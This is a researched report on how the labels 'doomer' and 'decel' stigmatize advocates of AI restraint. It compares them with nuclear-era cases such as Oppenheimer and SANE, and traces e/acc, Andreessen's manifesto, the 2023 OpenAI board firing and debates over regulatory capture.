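# "Doomer," "decel" and the stigma on calls for AI restraint

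## What stigma is, and how advocates of nuclear restraint once carried it

"Doomer" and "decel" are usually insulting labels for people who warn about advanced artificial intelligence. A doomer thinks AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and a decel, short for "decelerationist," wants AI development slowed. Both words began as internet slang, and by 2026 investors and White House advisers were using them. Some people given these labels reply that the disgrace belongs to the companies racing to build the technology. Which side carries the stigma, with which audience, and how could an observer tell?

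In this report, *superintelligence* means AI that would exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual work, and *restraint* means any deliberate limit on AI development, from a slower pace or binding safety rules to a pause or a ban. Fear of superintelligence and a wish for restraint often go together, but people can hold one without the other. An engineer may think catastrophe is a real possibility and still build AI, and a labor union may want AI slowed for reasons unrelated to extinction. Labels like "doomer" and "decel" blur this difference, so each use needs to be checked for which view it discredits.

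### From insult to stigma

The modern study of stigma starts with the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1963 book *Stigma*, which described an attribute that is "deeply discrediting" and that turns its bearer from a whole person into "a tainted, discounted one." Goffman also warned that stigma needs to be described in terms of relationships more than attributes. A trait discredits someone only when it conflicts with what particular people expect of a person in that position. For example, the belief that AI may kill everyone could discredit a start-up founder with potential investors, but it would probably not discredit a novelist with readers.

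Later researchers tended to forget the warning and to treat stigma as something inside the stigmatized person. Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, tried to correct this by defining stigma as several things occurring together. People single out a difference and label it, and prevailing beliefs tie the label to bad characteristics, which is stereotyping. The label separates "them" from "us," and the labeled people lose status and face discrimination. All of this depends on power, because only some groups can make their labels have these effects.

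Link and Phelan preferred "label" to "mark" or "attribute" because people affix labels, and because calling something a label leaves open whether it is true. A historian can study the stigma on women accused of witchcraft without believing in witchcraft. Similarly, establishing whether "doomer" is a stigma doesn't show whether AI is dangerous.

In a 1987 experiment, Link and colleagues gave respondents a description of a person. They told a random half that the person was a former mental patient and the rest that the person was a former back-pain patient. They also asked how dangerous respondents thought mental patients were in general. That belief strongly predicted whether respondents rejected the former mental patient, but had no bearing on how they treated the former back-pain patient. The label did harm through a belief that people already held, so it would do little harm where nobody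 accepted the stereotype.

Separation often shows in grammar. Link and Phelan observe that a person *has* cancer but *is* a schizophrenic. The word "doomer" likewise turns someone who has a worry about extinction into a type of person. Discrimination can operate through institutions and through the targets themselves, as well as through one person mistreating another. People who expect rejection may act defensively or avoid contact, and so end up with fewer acquaintances and lower incomes even though nobody has turned them away.

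Under Link and Phelan's definition, an insult alone is not a stigma, because stigma also requires power. They imagine patients in a psychiatric program who call some of the staff "pill pushers." The patients stereotype these staff as cold and arrogant, avoid them, and joke about them. Every part of the process except power is present, but the staff do not become a stigmatized group, because the patients lack the power to harm them seriously. If power were not required, they note, lawyers, politicians and Wall Street investors would all count as stigmatized. Link and Phelan propose asking whether the people doing the labeling can make the whole culture notice the difference and accept the stereotype, keep the groups separate, and control access to things like jobs, schools and housing.

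An anonymous account that calls a professor a doomer has little power over the professor, like the patients in Link and Phelan's example, while an investor who uses the same word and then refuses to fund the professor's company has real power. Many cases fall between these two, and Link and Phelan treat stigma as a matter of degree.

The concept fits this dispute less well. Link and Phelan had in mind people with mental illness and members of racial minorities, who face disadvantages in many areas, such as housing, health and income. Physicists who advise governments and researchers at AI companies are mostly well paid and well connected. If they carry a stigma, it is limited to a position they hold and they feel it only around certain people.

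### Answering a stigma, and moving it onto an act

Targets of stigma can respond, and their response affects who ends up in disgrace. In *Stigma Management in International Relations*, Adler-Nissen (2014) applied Goffman's ideas to relations between states and found three ways of coping. A state may recognize the stigma, accepting both the standard and the verdict, and try to regain acceptance. West Germany did this after 1945. The occupying armies at first forbade their soldiers even to speak to German children, but a decade later the country was in NATO, and eventually its handling of its past became a model for others. A state may instead reject the stigma, as Austria did, agreeing that the offense is shameful but denying that it committed it. Or it may treat the stigma as a source of pride, as Cuba did. Adler-Nissen calls this third response counter-stigmatization, and where it succeeds,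 onlookers come to see the accusers as the offenders. Here, *counter-stigma* means any attempt by a stigmatized group to turn the discredit back on those who impose it.

A state's choice among these responses depends partly on its resources and partly on whether it shares the norm behind the accusation. The same should hold for people. Someone who agrees that holding back technology is shameful will object to being called a decel, while someone who disagrees may adopt the word.

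Adler-Nissen also stresses that stigma takes work to impose. The group imposing it, which she calls an "audience of normals," has to form and hold together in each case. Governments have called other states "rogue" or "failed" with no lasting result. *When Stigmatization Fails* examines the response to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Many governments isolated Russia and imposed sanctions, but it still launched its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The article attributes this failure mostly to the accusers, who could not keep a committed audience together or make the penalties painful enough, and partly to Russia's counter-stigma.

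Stigma can fall on an act as well as on a kind of person or state, as in the examples above. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, traced the growth of the *nuclear taboo*, the norm that makes using nuclear weapons first seem abhorrent and not merely unwise. She defines the taboo as what people believe about first use, not as the fact that nobody has used the weapons since 1945. Anyone who contemplates the act takes on some of its stigma. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, told colleagues in 1957 that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local war, the world would see it as a ruthless military power, as it had seen Germany. Dean Rusk, a later secretary of state, wrote that Americans would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations.

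Tannenwald's history is consistent with Link and Phelan's account, because a group can be weak in one respect and powerful in another. She describes the movement behind the taboo as a coalition of the weak: scientists, churches, pacifists, housewives, students and governments without nuclear weapons, working against the declared wishes of the United States. The movement could not take Dulles's job away, but it had influence over voters and allies whom elected leaders needed, and from the early 1960s non-aligned countries had a majority in the UN General Assembly. That was enough to make using nuclear weapons very difficult politically. One side of an argument may have power over a decision while the other has power over people's careers.

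### A test by audience

These accounts suggest a four-question test for stigma that can be applied to either side of the AI dispute, one audience at a time. Do people in that audience use the label? Do they believe the stereotype that comes with it? Does the target lose anything because of the label, such as a job, funding, access or an election? Does the target hide the view to avoid that loss? The relevant audiences are the technology industry, US officials, the public, and foreign governments.

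The use of a label is the easiest to establish and the least informative, since the label may be only an insult. Polls can measure belief, and so can experiments that attach a label at random, as Link's did. Showing that a label led to lost jobs or funding requires a comparison with similar people who escaped it, because people lose both for all sorts of reasons. Hiding is the hardest to establish, because silence can come from a confidentiality agreement or a change of mind as easily as from fear. The best evidence of it is a gap between what people say in public and what the same people say anonymously.

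The answers may differ between audiences, and both sides can meet the test at once. Investors could shun people who want AI slowed in the same year that voters come to despise the people building it. In the nuclear case, both sides were stigmatized for decades, and enough time has passed to see the consequences.

### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against it.

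The members gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They were alarmed that, once engineers had solved ignition, adding cheap deuterium would make the explosion as large as anyone liked, limited only by what could be delivered. They expected a weapon some hundreds of times as powerful as the existing bombs, and saw no way to use it that would spare civilians. Six members signed an annex that warned it might become "a weapon of genocide" and said nobody should ever produce it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate annex that called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light." They wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge against it, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

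The six also answered the objection that the Soviets might build the weapon anyway. They argued that an American project would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used such a bomb, the United States could retaliate just as well with its large stock of atomic bombs. They wanted restraint on only one line of nuclear weapons development. In the same report, the committee asked for more work on tactical atomic weapons and for studies of how to expand the production of fissionable material.

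President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. After the government declassified the committee's report, Herbert York argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that its advice had been basically correct.

The penalty came in 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing on his loyalty, ending his work as a government adviser. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed part of the cross-examination. Oppenheimer testified that the committee had made clear in 1949 that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, then read from the annex Oppenheimer had signed, which said that "a super bomb should never be produced." Oppenheimer conceded that the annex opposed the program itself, not only a crash effort.

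The first three questions of the test have fairly clear answers when the audience is US officials. Officials voiced the suspicion that Oppenheimer was disloyal, enough of them believed it or found it useful, and Oppenheimer lost his position because of it. The exchange with Robb also suggests an answer to the question about hiding, since Oppenheimer, under accusation, described his old opinion as milder than the text he had signed. He may have been retreating from that opinion, or he may have sincerely remembered what the committee had told the commission in discussion.

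It is less clear what the stigma was attached to, but it was probably the combination of opposing the hydrogen bomb and having a Communist past. The commission's majority stated that it gave no weight to Oppenheimer's opinions of 1949 and cited his character and his associations with Communists. The careers of two other signatories suggest that this was more than a pretext. Rabi, whose language in 1949 had been harsher than Oppenheimer's, took over as chairman of the same committee in 1952. James Conant, who had joined Oppenheimer in the committee's majority opinion, was the senior US representative in West Germany at the time of the hearing. If opposition to the hydrogen bomb had been enough to ruin a person, it should have ruined them too. Combined with a Communist past, though, it let opponents invoke a stereotype that officials of the 1950s already believed, and a scientist with a similar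 past would have had good reason to keep quiet.

The government withdrew its verdict on Oppenheimer after 68 years, long after his death. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) attributes the revocation of his security clearance to a flawed process that violated the commission's own regulations. That finding concerns procedure and leaves open whether he was right about the bomb.

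### SANE and the nuclear freeze

Opponents used the same stereotype against organizations. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), led by the writer Norman Cousins, went public in November 1957. According to EBSCO's reference entry, fear of radioactive fallout from weapons tests quickly brought it members. In May 1960, six days before SANE's New York branch filled Madison Square Garden for a rally, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee held a hearing on allegations that Communists had planned and organized the event. The hearing was published as *Communist Infiltration in the Nuclear Test Ban Movement* (1960). Senator Thomas Dodd led the inquiry, and the subcommittee subpoenaed one of the rally's planners, Harry Abrams.

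SANE's national leaders chose not to fight. According to the International Disarmament Institute's *Communism and Anticommunism*, they wanted the American establishment to take them seriously, and they reorganized the New York chapter to protect the rest of the organization. In Adler-Nissen's terms this was stigma rejection, because the board accepted that a peace group with Communists in it would be disreputable and set out to prove that SANE was not one. The effort weakened SANE and did not end the accusations. According to EBSCO, membership fell drastically and several prominent sponsors resigned. When the charges resurfaced in March 1961, The Harvard Crimson quoted the historian H. Stuart Hughes, a SANE sponsor, who thought the senators wanted to discredit the whole peace and disarmament movement by linking it to communism. SANE's defenders pointed out that its program agreed with the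 official US position on disarmament.

The subcommittee directly caused only part of the harm to SANE. The rest came from the organization's attempt to stay respectable, which fits Link and Phelan's description of how stigma can harm its targets through their own behavior. SANE kept stating its opinion of nuclear tests in public rather than hiding it, but it cut itself off from some of the people who shared that opinion.

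The suspicion had some basis for the movement as a whole. In 1950 the World Peace Council, which Communists led, launched the Stockholm petition to ban the bomb, and 500 million people signed it. Tannenwald considers the petition partly an instrument of Soviet strategy, but one that also appealed to people with no interest in that strategy. Officials used the Communist ties of some advocates against all of them. They also went well beyond hearings. Tannenwald, drawing on the historian Lawrence Wittner and others, reports that the United States and other Western governments watched peace groups, tried to derail scientists' meetings, withheld information about radiation and put out pro-nuclear propaganda that they sometimes knew to be false.

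By 1982 the charge had much less force. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union together stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification on both sides. On October 4, President Reagan told veterans in Columbus, Ohio, that the movement was inspired by "some who want the weakening of America" and who were manipulating many honest and sincere people (Reagan Library, 1982). At a press conference in November he went further, saying that foreign agents had been sent to help create the movement and keep it going.

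Randall Forsberg, a founder of the campaign, replied in *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, published in The Christian Science Monitor. She traced the president's claims to a *Reader's Digest* article and disputed its three allegations. She wrote that the campaign had published its founding appeal in April 1980, before the 1981 speech by the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that it had allegedly followed. The two Soviet guests at its first conference, she said, had come to speak in public and had been unenthusiastic about a freeze. She added that the activist who attended a pro-Soviet group's meeting had stayed two hours, to make sure his own organization was not involved.

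Reagan's wording was more careful than Dodd's hearing had been. He described most freeze supporters as sincere dupes, which avoided insulting many voters and discredited only a few unnamed organizers. He also said he wanted a freeze himself once negotiators had brought both arsenals down to equal levels, which made it hard to present the idea as disloyal. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982) broadcast his accusation next to an advertisement for the freeze less than a week before the November elections. According to a history of the campaign published by Macmillan, freeze resolutions then won in a number of states, and the movement had drawn support from every class and almost every region, including from Republicans. The campaign later faded, which the same history connects with Reagan's missile-defense plan and his re-election in 1984, not with the story about foreign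 agents.

The label did the most harm where officials had power over the target, through a clearance or a subpoena, for example. It hurt weapons scientists, the nearest equivalent of today's technology industry, because they depended on the government for access. Its effect on the public weakened over time. Abroad, the discredit fell mostly on the American government, which worried during the 1950s about its disgrace in much of the world even as advocates of restraint were under suspicion in Washington. From 1961 the non-aligned states passed UN resolutions that equated the use of nuclear weapons with crimes against humanity, and American diplomats came under pressure to show progress on arms control.

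### Whether the stigma slowed the norm

The order of events gives the best evidence. Shortly after the war, about 86 percent of Americans in one survey approved of the atomic bombings of Japan. In October 1953 Dulles was already complaining to the National Security Council that "we must manage to remove the taboo" on using the weapons. The Eisenhower administration spent the next five years trying to remove it. The administration included small nuclear weapons in military plans, and Dulles argued in speeches and articles that they were not different in kind from other arms. Yet in the middle of the decade, at about the time Oppenheimer lost his clearance, most Americans came to support a policy of no first use. By 1958 Eisenhower was telling advisers that the new weapons were less powerful than world opinion. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing that year. By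 the early 1960s, in Tannenwald's judgment, the taboo had largely prevailed.

Those dates suggest that the stigma on advocates accompanied their campaigns more than it hindered them. Truman rejected the advice on the hydrogen bomb four years before the hearing that disgraced its best-known author, so the disgrace cannot explain the defeat. The Senate investigated SANE after most of the change in opinion had already happened. Three years later, the Limited Test Ban Treaty gave SANE part of what it had sought, even though the organization had never recovered its standing. EBSCO's account links the treaty to the fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, which accusations against peace groups could not have undone.

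The norm also had many sources of support that were unaffected when one committee in New York was discredited. Truman kept the bombs in civilian custody and disliked the idea of using them again. The UN had created the category of "weapons of mass destruction" in 1948, and each crisis that passed without a nuclear strike set a precedent. Tannenwald suggests that luck also played a part, since the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

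The norm might still have spread faster or further if its advocates had been considered respectable. The treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal, and the United States never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. With more support, SANE might have obtained more. Testing this would require comparing countries where peace groups met more and less suspicion, but Tannenwald's evidence comes mainly from decisions in Washington. The stigma certainly harmed advocates personally, but we can only guess whether it delayed the norm.

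Scholars have long disputed whether the norm had any effect. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, thinks prudence explains the non-use of nuclear weapons better than an internalized taboo does, because leaders feared the material consequences and setting a precedent. Tannenwald answers that leaders talked among themselves as though a taboo bound them, even those who resented it, like Dulles. This is good evidence that prudence was not the only reason, since leaders who resented the constraint had little reason to invent it, but it does not show how much the taboo mattered compared with the fear of retaliation. *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes more recent research that compares the moral and strategic explanations using survey experiments, war games and virtual-reality crises, without much new theory to connect them.

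The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with AI is that the taboo forbids using nuclear weapons first but never forbade building them. The nuclear powers developed, tested and stockpiled the bombs throughout the years in which using them became unthinkable, and Tannenwald lists this among the ways in which the norm differs from an ordinary taboo. People who want restraint on superintelligence want to limit its development, many of them because they believe the danger begins once the system exists. The matching episode in nuclear history is therefore the 1949 advice against developing the hydrogen bomb, which failed. The advisers had an easier case to make in one respect, because they could tell the public that the hydrogen bomb had no known or foreseeable use outside war, whereas more than a billion people already use AI.

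The movement did win one limit on the development of nuclear weapons, the first ban in history on testing a weapon. By 1953 scientists had found radioactive strontium from the tests in animal bones and milk products, which gave people who had never thought about nuclear strategy a reason to want the tests stopped. Advocates of AI restraint may not get similar help.

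## How "doomer" and "decel" became insults, 2018 to 2023

"Doomer" is older than the argument about AI. By 2008, people on internet forums about peak oil (the point after which world oil production would decline for good) used it for members who expected society to collapse. Some prepared for disaster. One Canadian who called himself a doomer advised visitors to his website to modify their homes for the apocalypse and consider not having children.

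In September 2018 users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, began posting a cartoon of the Doomer, a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had "simply stopped trying." He was one of several mocking characters with names modeled on "boomer." A year later the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that it was too late to avert climate catastrophe, and the dispute over his essay introduced the word to many general readers. In the climate debate, "doomer" usually means someone who has given up. The climate scientist Michael Mann complained that such "doomist" arguments as Franzen's led to the same inaction as denying climate change.

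Most of the people called "doomers" in the AI debate think a catastrophe is possible or likely and work to prevent it rather than giving up. The word spread among people who follow AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and some of those who worried about AI risk used it themselves. One participant in a 2023 debate on LessWrong, an online forum where many of them write, reported hearing it often at AI safety organizations in Berkeley, where people used it without mockery as shorthand for a real cluster of views. On Twitter it was more often an insult.

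### What "doomer" runs together

The word can refer to a probability of catastrophe, to a gloomy temperament, or to a policy of holding AI back. Three imaginary people show how these come apart:

- An economist thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, and wants a treaty against building superintelligence. She is cheerful by nature, but 5 percent of eight billion lives is 400 million, and she would not accept that risk from any other technology.
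- A programmer puts the chance at 90 percent and opposes every AI law, because he expects governments to use such laws to seize the technology for themselves.
- A civil rights lawyer thinks extinction is science fiction, but wants strict rules for AI that companies and police forces use to make decisions about people.

Someone who calls all three doomers will usually answer the wrong argument. Evidence that 90 percent is far too high would not weaken the economist's case for a treaty, which rests on a much smaller number. Proof that AI could never cause extinction would remove her reason but not the lawyer's. An accelerationist who shuns the programmer as an enemy of progress loses an ally against regulation.

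Real people are just as hard to sort. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer on the slang term for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, gives the example of Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Asked for her p(doom), Khan said she was an optimist, but when the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15 percent. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) placed Elon Musk at the head of the doomers, although Musk had founded an AI company that same year.

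### The 2023 debate over using the word

The LessWrong debate began with a post that made three complaints about the word "doomer." One was that it turns a belief into an identity, much as Link and Phelan observed of psychiatric labels. People who have become "doomers" must leave a group to change their minds, and their opponents find it easier to dismiss the group than to answer its arguments. The other two were that outsiders had chosen the word and that they often used it with contempt.

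The post's remaining complaint was that "doomer" was ambiguous. The writer had assumed it meant someone who put the chance of doom at about 80 percent or more, but a few people asked at a party disagreed. Some used the word for anyone seriously worried, even at 5 percent. Others meant only the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone.

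The post proposed "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned," or stating the view itself, such as "people who assign 80 percent or more to doom." Stating the view takes more words, but the post argued that making it slightly harder to talk about people instead of ideas might be good. Commenters found problems with the short substitutes. "AI pessimist" would also describe Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, researchers who are scathing about both present-day AI and predictions of extinction. One commenter used "doomer" for people who combine a high estimate with specific beliefs about how AI will develop, such as a very fast final stage, and suggested "MIRI-style pessimist," after the institute's initials, as a name for that combination. Later Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, proposed a scale from "AGI-wary," for estimates of about 2 to 20 percent, to "AGI-grim," for those above 80. (AGI, or artificial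 general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most tasks.) He suggested separate words for what people want done about the risk. None of these terms caught on.

A commenter replied more pointedly, defending their continued use of "doomer." People worried about AI had once called themselves the "AI safety" or "AI alignment" community, the commenter wrote, until Yudkowsky campaigned to replace those names with "AI notkilleveryoneism," which few people adopted. The commenter argued that this left a movement spending tens of millions of dollars a year on political advocacy without a name its members endorsed, and that critics were told "AI safety" was inaccurate and "doomer" was rude. The commenter chose the rude term, but offered to switch once the group agreed on a better one.

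This reply shows that critics need a name for the movement to discuss its political program, but not that they need to use that name for everyone who shares one of its beliefs. "Doomer" may be a tolerable nickname for a lobby in Washington and still be a bad description of an economist with a 5 percent estimate. Another commenter doubted that vocabulary mattered much and blamed social media, where tribalism rewards people for performing to their own followers. If that is right, any substitute for "doomer" would soon have become an insult too.

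### The movement that gave the world "decel"

"Decel" comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced in May 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Jezos admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. Prominent investors took up the cause, including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

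Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, start their reasoning with physics. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more energy from their surroundings and dissipate it. Living things do this, and do more of it by copying themselves. Intelligence helps them find new sources of energy. Jezos and bayeslord regard companies and states as larger organisms of the same kind, and capitalism, which moves resources to whichever uses them best, as a form of intelligence. They see artificial intelligence as the next step in a process that began with the first cells. Accelerationists want to follow this "will of the universe" and have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate," so they can accept a future in which machines carry intelligence to the stars.

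*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes a separate argument against regulation. It argues that an economy is too complex for anyone to predict, that regulators have poor information and crude models of it, and that their rules make companies more alike. It cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more among its members. By analogy, a rule that made every AI company cautious in the same way would slow the discovery of what works.

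To someone who believes that growing intelligence is both the direction of nature and the source of future cures and wealth, delay is morally harmful, and a person who wants to go slower is obstructing life itself. Dodds's *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* quotes Verdon as writing, "Acceleration or death are the only two options." Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* notes that "decel" presumably also plays on "incel," internet slang for men who are bitter about being unable to find a sexual partner. Accelerationists didn't limit the word to AI. The New Atlantis describes a decel as anyone with a passive, overcautious attitude to the future, and the typical decel in the industry as an employee of a large technology company who prefers promotions to making history.

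Critics object that the argument from physics infers what people ought to do from what the universe does. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body back. According to a contributor to the discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, accelerationists tend to answer that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But if nobody can stop the process, decels can't do any harm, and there is no reason to be angry with them. Thermodynamics also determines only which way a reaction can go, not how fast, and a reaction that goes too fast can explode.

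The argument about regulation is better, because it doesn't depend on the physics, and many people who have never heard of e/acc believe some version of it. Its weakness is that variety helps only when failures are survivable. When a company goes bankrupt, the remaining companies can learn from it, but nobody would remain to learn from an AI that killed everyone. Accelerationists therefore need to show that such a failure is very unlikely, a claim that the people they call decels dispute.

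Views within the movement also varied more than its slogans suggested. Its founders repeatedly said they supported work to make AI reliable and aligned with human welfare. Nick Davidov, an investor, told Dodds that for him e/acc was about solving present problems, and that progress would create the wealth to repair the damage it caused.

### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought these ideas to a much larger audience. In June 2023 he compared people alarmed about AI to the Baptists whose campaign for Prohibition enriched bootleggers. On October 16 he published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto," a 5,200-word essay praising technology and free markets.

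Near the end of his manifesto, Marc Andreessen named his enemies. *Techno Optimist Manifesto*, by the artist Grosser, blacks out most of Andreessen's text but leaves a few phrases, including "We have enemies" and "Our enemy is deceleration, de-growth, depopulation." VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto, names enemies including ESG, trust and safety* lists others, including the teams that police abuse on internet platforms. Andreessen presented these enemies as bad ideas. However, he also wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* quotes him calling deaths that a prevented AI could have averted "a form of murder." That accusation can only apply to the people who hold those ideas.

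Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen would have had a powerful argument if he had stopped before his list of enemies, because slowing a technology does carry risks. If AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a year's delay would mean a million more deaths. But a delay might also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the probability of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, because 0.75 percent of eight billion people is 60 million. If AI would prevent one million deaths a year, the reduction would only have to be about one in 8,000.

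These figures count only people alive now, and they don't show that a delay would reduce the risk. It might not if a less careful rival used the year to catch up. But Andreessen's accusation depends on the assumption that a delay would add little or no safety, and by using the word "murder" he treats that assumption as settled.

In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, the psychologist Marcus objected that he was a techno-optimist too, had founded two AI companies, and that people should not be treated as the enemy for pointing out risks. By the autumn of 2023, journalists outside the movement also knew the insult, and a writer at 404 Media expected to be called a "decel" for criticizing the manifesto.

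### The labels at OpenAI

On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and explained little else. Some of them had ties to effective altruism, and accelerationists quickly attributed the firing to those ties.

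Eight hours after the firing, the AI entrepreneur Christian Lewis called it the "doomer terrorist opening salvo." Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and, as Lichtenberg reported, shared a thread started by Matt Parlmer, the head of a manufacturing company. Parlmer told "Doomer people" that everybody was ready to "bounce you out of polite sane person company." Verdon, still using his pseudonym, replied that nobody would trust effective altruists or doomers again, and advised readers to make sure their boards were friendly to e/acc.

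"Doomer" was the more common insult in these posts, and "decel" appeared more in the commentary that followed. The newsletter essay *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* asked what the episode revealed about the industry's relationship with "decels and doomers." Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI* (2023) summarized the more lurid accounts, in which the "decelerationists" had used their majority to vote out the "accelerationists." Some news coverage adopted the same story before anyone had established the facts. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) said under its headline that "doomers and boomers" were fighting for dominance, then said that the board's reasons were unclear.

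The story implied that the board had fired Altman because it feared extinction and wanted to slow AI development. The first evidence against this came within three days, when Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, became interim chief executive and said he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting. Shear (2023) wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety," and that he was "not crazy enough to take this job without board support for commercializing" OpenAI's models. Readers on LessWrong suspected that the word "specific" left room for a more general disagreement.

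Shear's case shows how little the label "doomer" conveys. Gizmodo called him an AI doomer and said the board had certainly picked him for that reason, citing an interview in which he put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 50 percent. He had also favored slowing AI down. But he said he took the job on the condition that OpenAI would keep selling its products. Altman, whom the accelerationists were defending, had spent much of the year warning politicians that AI might threaten human existence, so he would also count as a doomer if the word meant anyone who feared extinction.

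Altman returned after five days of protest from employees and investors. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing and found that a breakdown in trust had led to it, not concerns about product safety or "the pace of development." This finding alone would be weak evidence, because OpenAI commissioned the review and released only a summary, in March 2024. But Toner and McCauley, who had lost their board seats, gave a similar account. *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (Techlife News, 2024) quotes their statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable."

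Sworn testimony followed in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission went to trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 about a "consistent pattern of lying." Altman denied being dishonest. People with opposed interests agree that the dispute was about trust, which is good evidence against the accelerationists' version, whoever is right about Altman's character.

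Safety was part of the dispute, though. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dispute, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026). TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the release of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the firing. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the board doubted its ability to oversee the company just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher."

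These complaints are about whether managers followed the company's safety procedures and told the board the truth, and none of this testimony describes a plan to slow OpenAI's research. Even a director who wanted AI developed as fast as possible could have made the same complaints. Someone who thought the technology might become very dangerous would probably have been less patient with evasions, so concern about future AI may have influenced the decision without being the reason for it.

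The simpler story persisted despite the evidence. After the WilmerHale summary appeared, a commenter on a forum for effective altruists, under the post *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, complained that many people still had an effective altruist coup as their "cached explanation" of the affair. Whether the labels harmed the directors is harder to establish. Toner and McCauley lost their seats, but almost all of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees had threatened to quit, which would probably have forced them out even if nobody had used the word "doomer." Verdon's advice about choosing boards called for exclusion more directly, but showing that it had any effect would require finding companies that rejected directors because of their views on AI risk.

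## The charge of regulatory capture, 2023 to 2024

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license companies that build the most capable AI models. Critics saw this as asking the state to keep out OpenAI's rivals. They accused him and other company leaders of *regulatory capture*, the bending of public rules to serve the firms they are meant to govern. Unlike "doomer" and "decel," which dismiss a person without giving a reason, this charge rests on a theory that economists have debated for half a century, so observers can check how well it fits.

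### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can give companies money, fix their prices, hamper substitutes, or keep new competitors out. Stigler thought established firms would usually rather have protection from newcomers than a subsidy, because newcomers would enter the industry to share the subsidy. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In the 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

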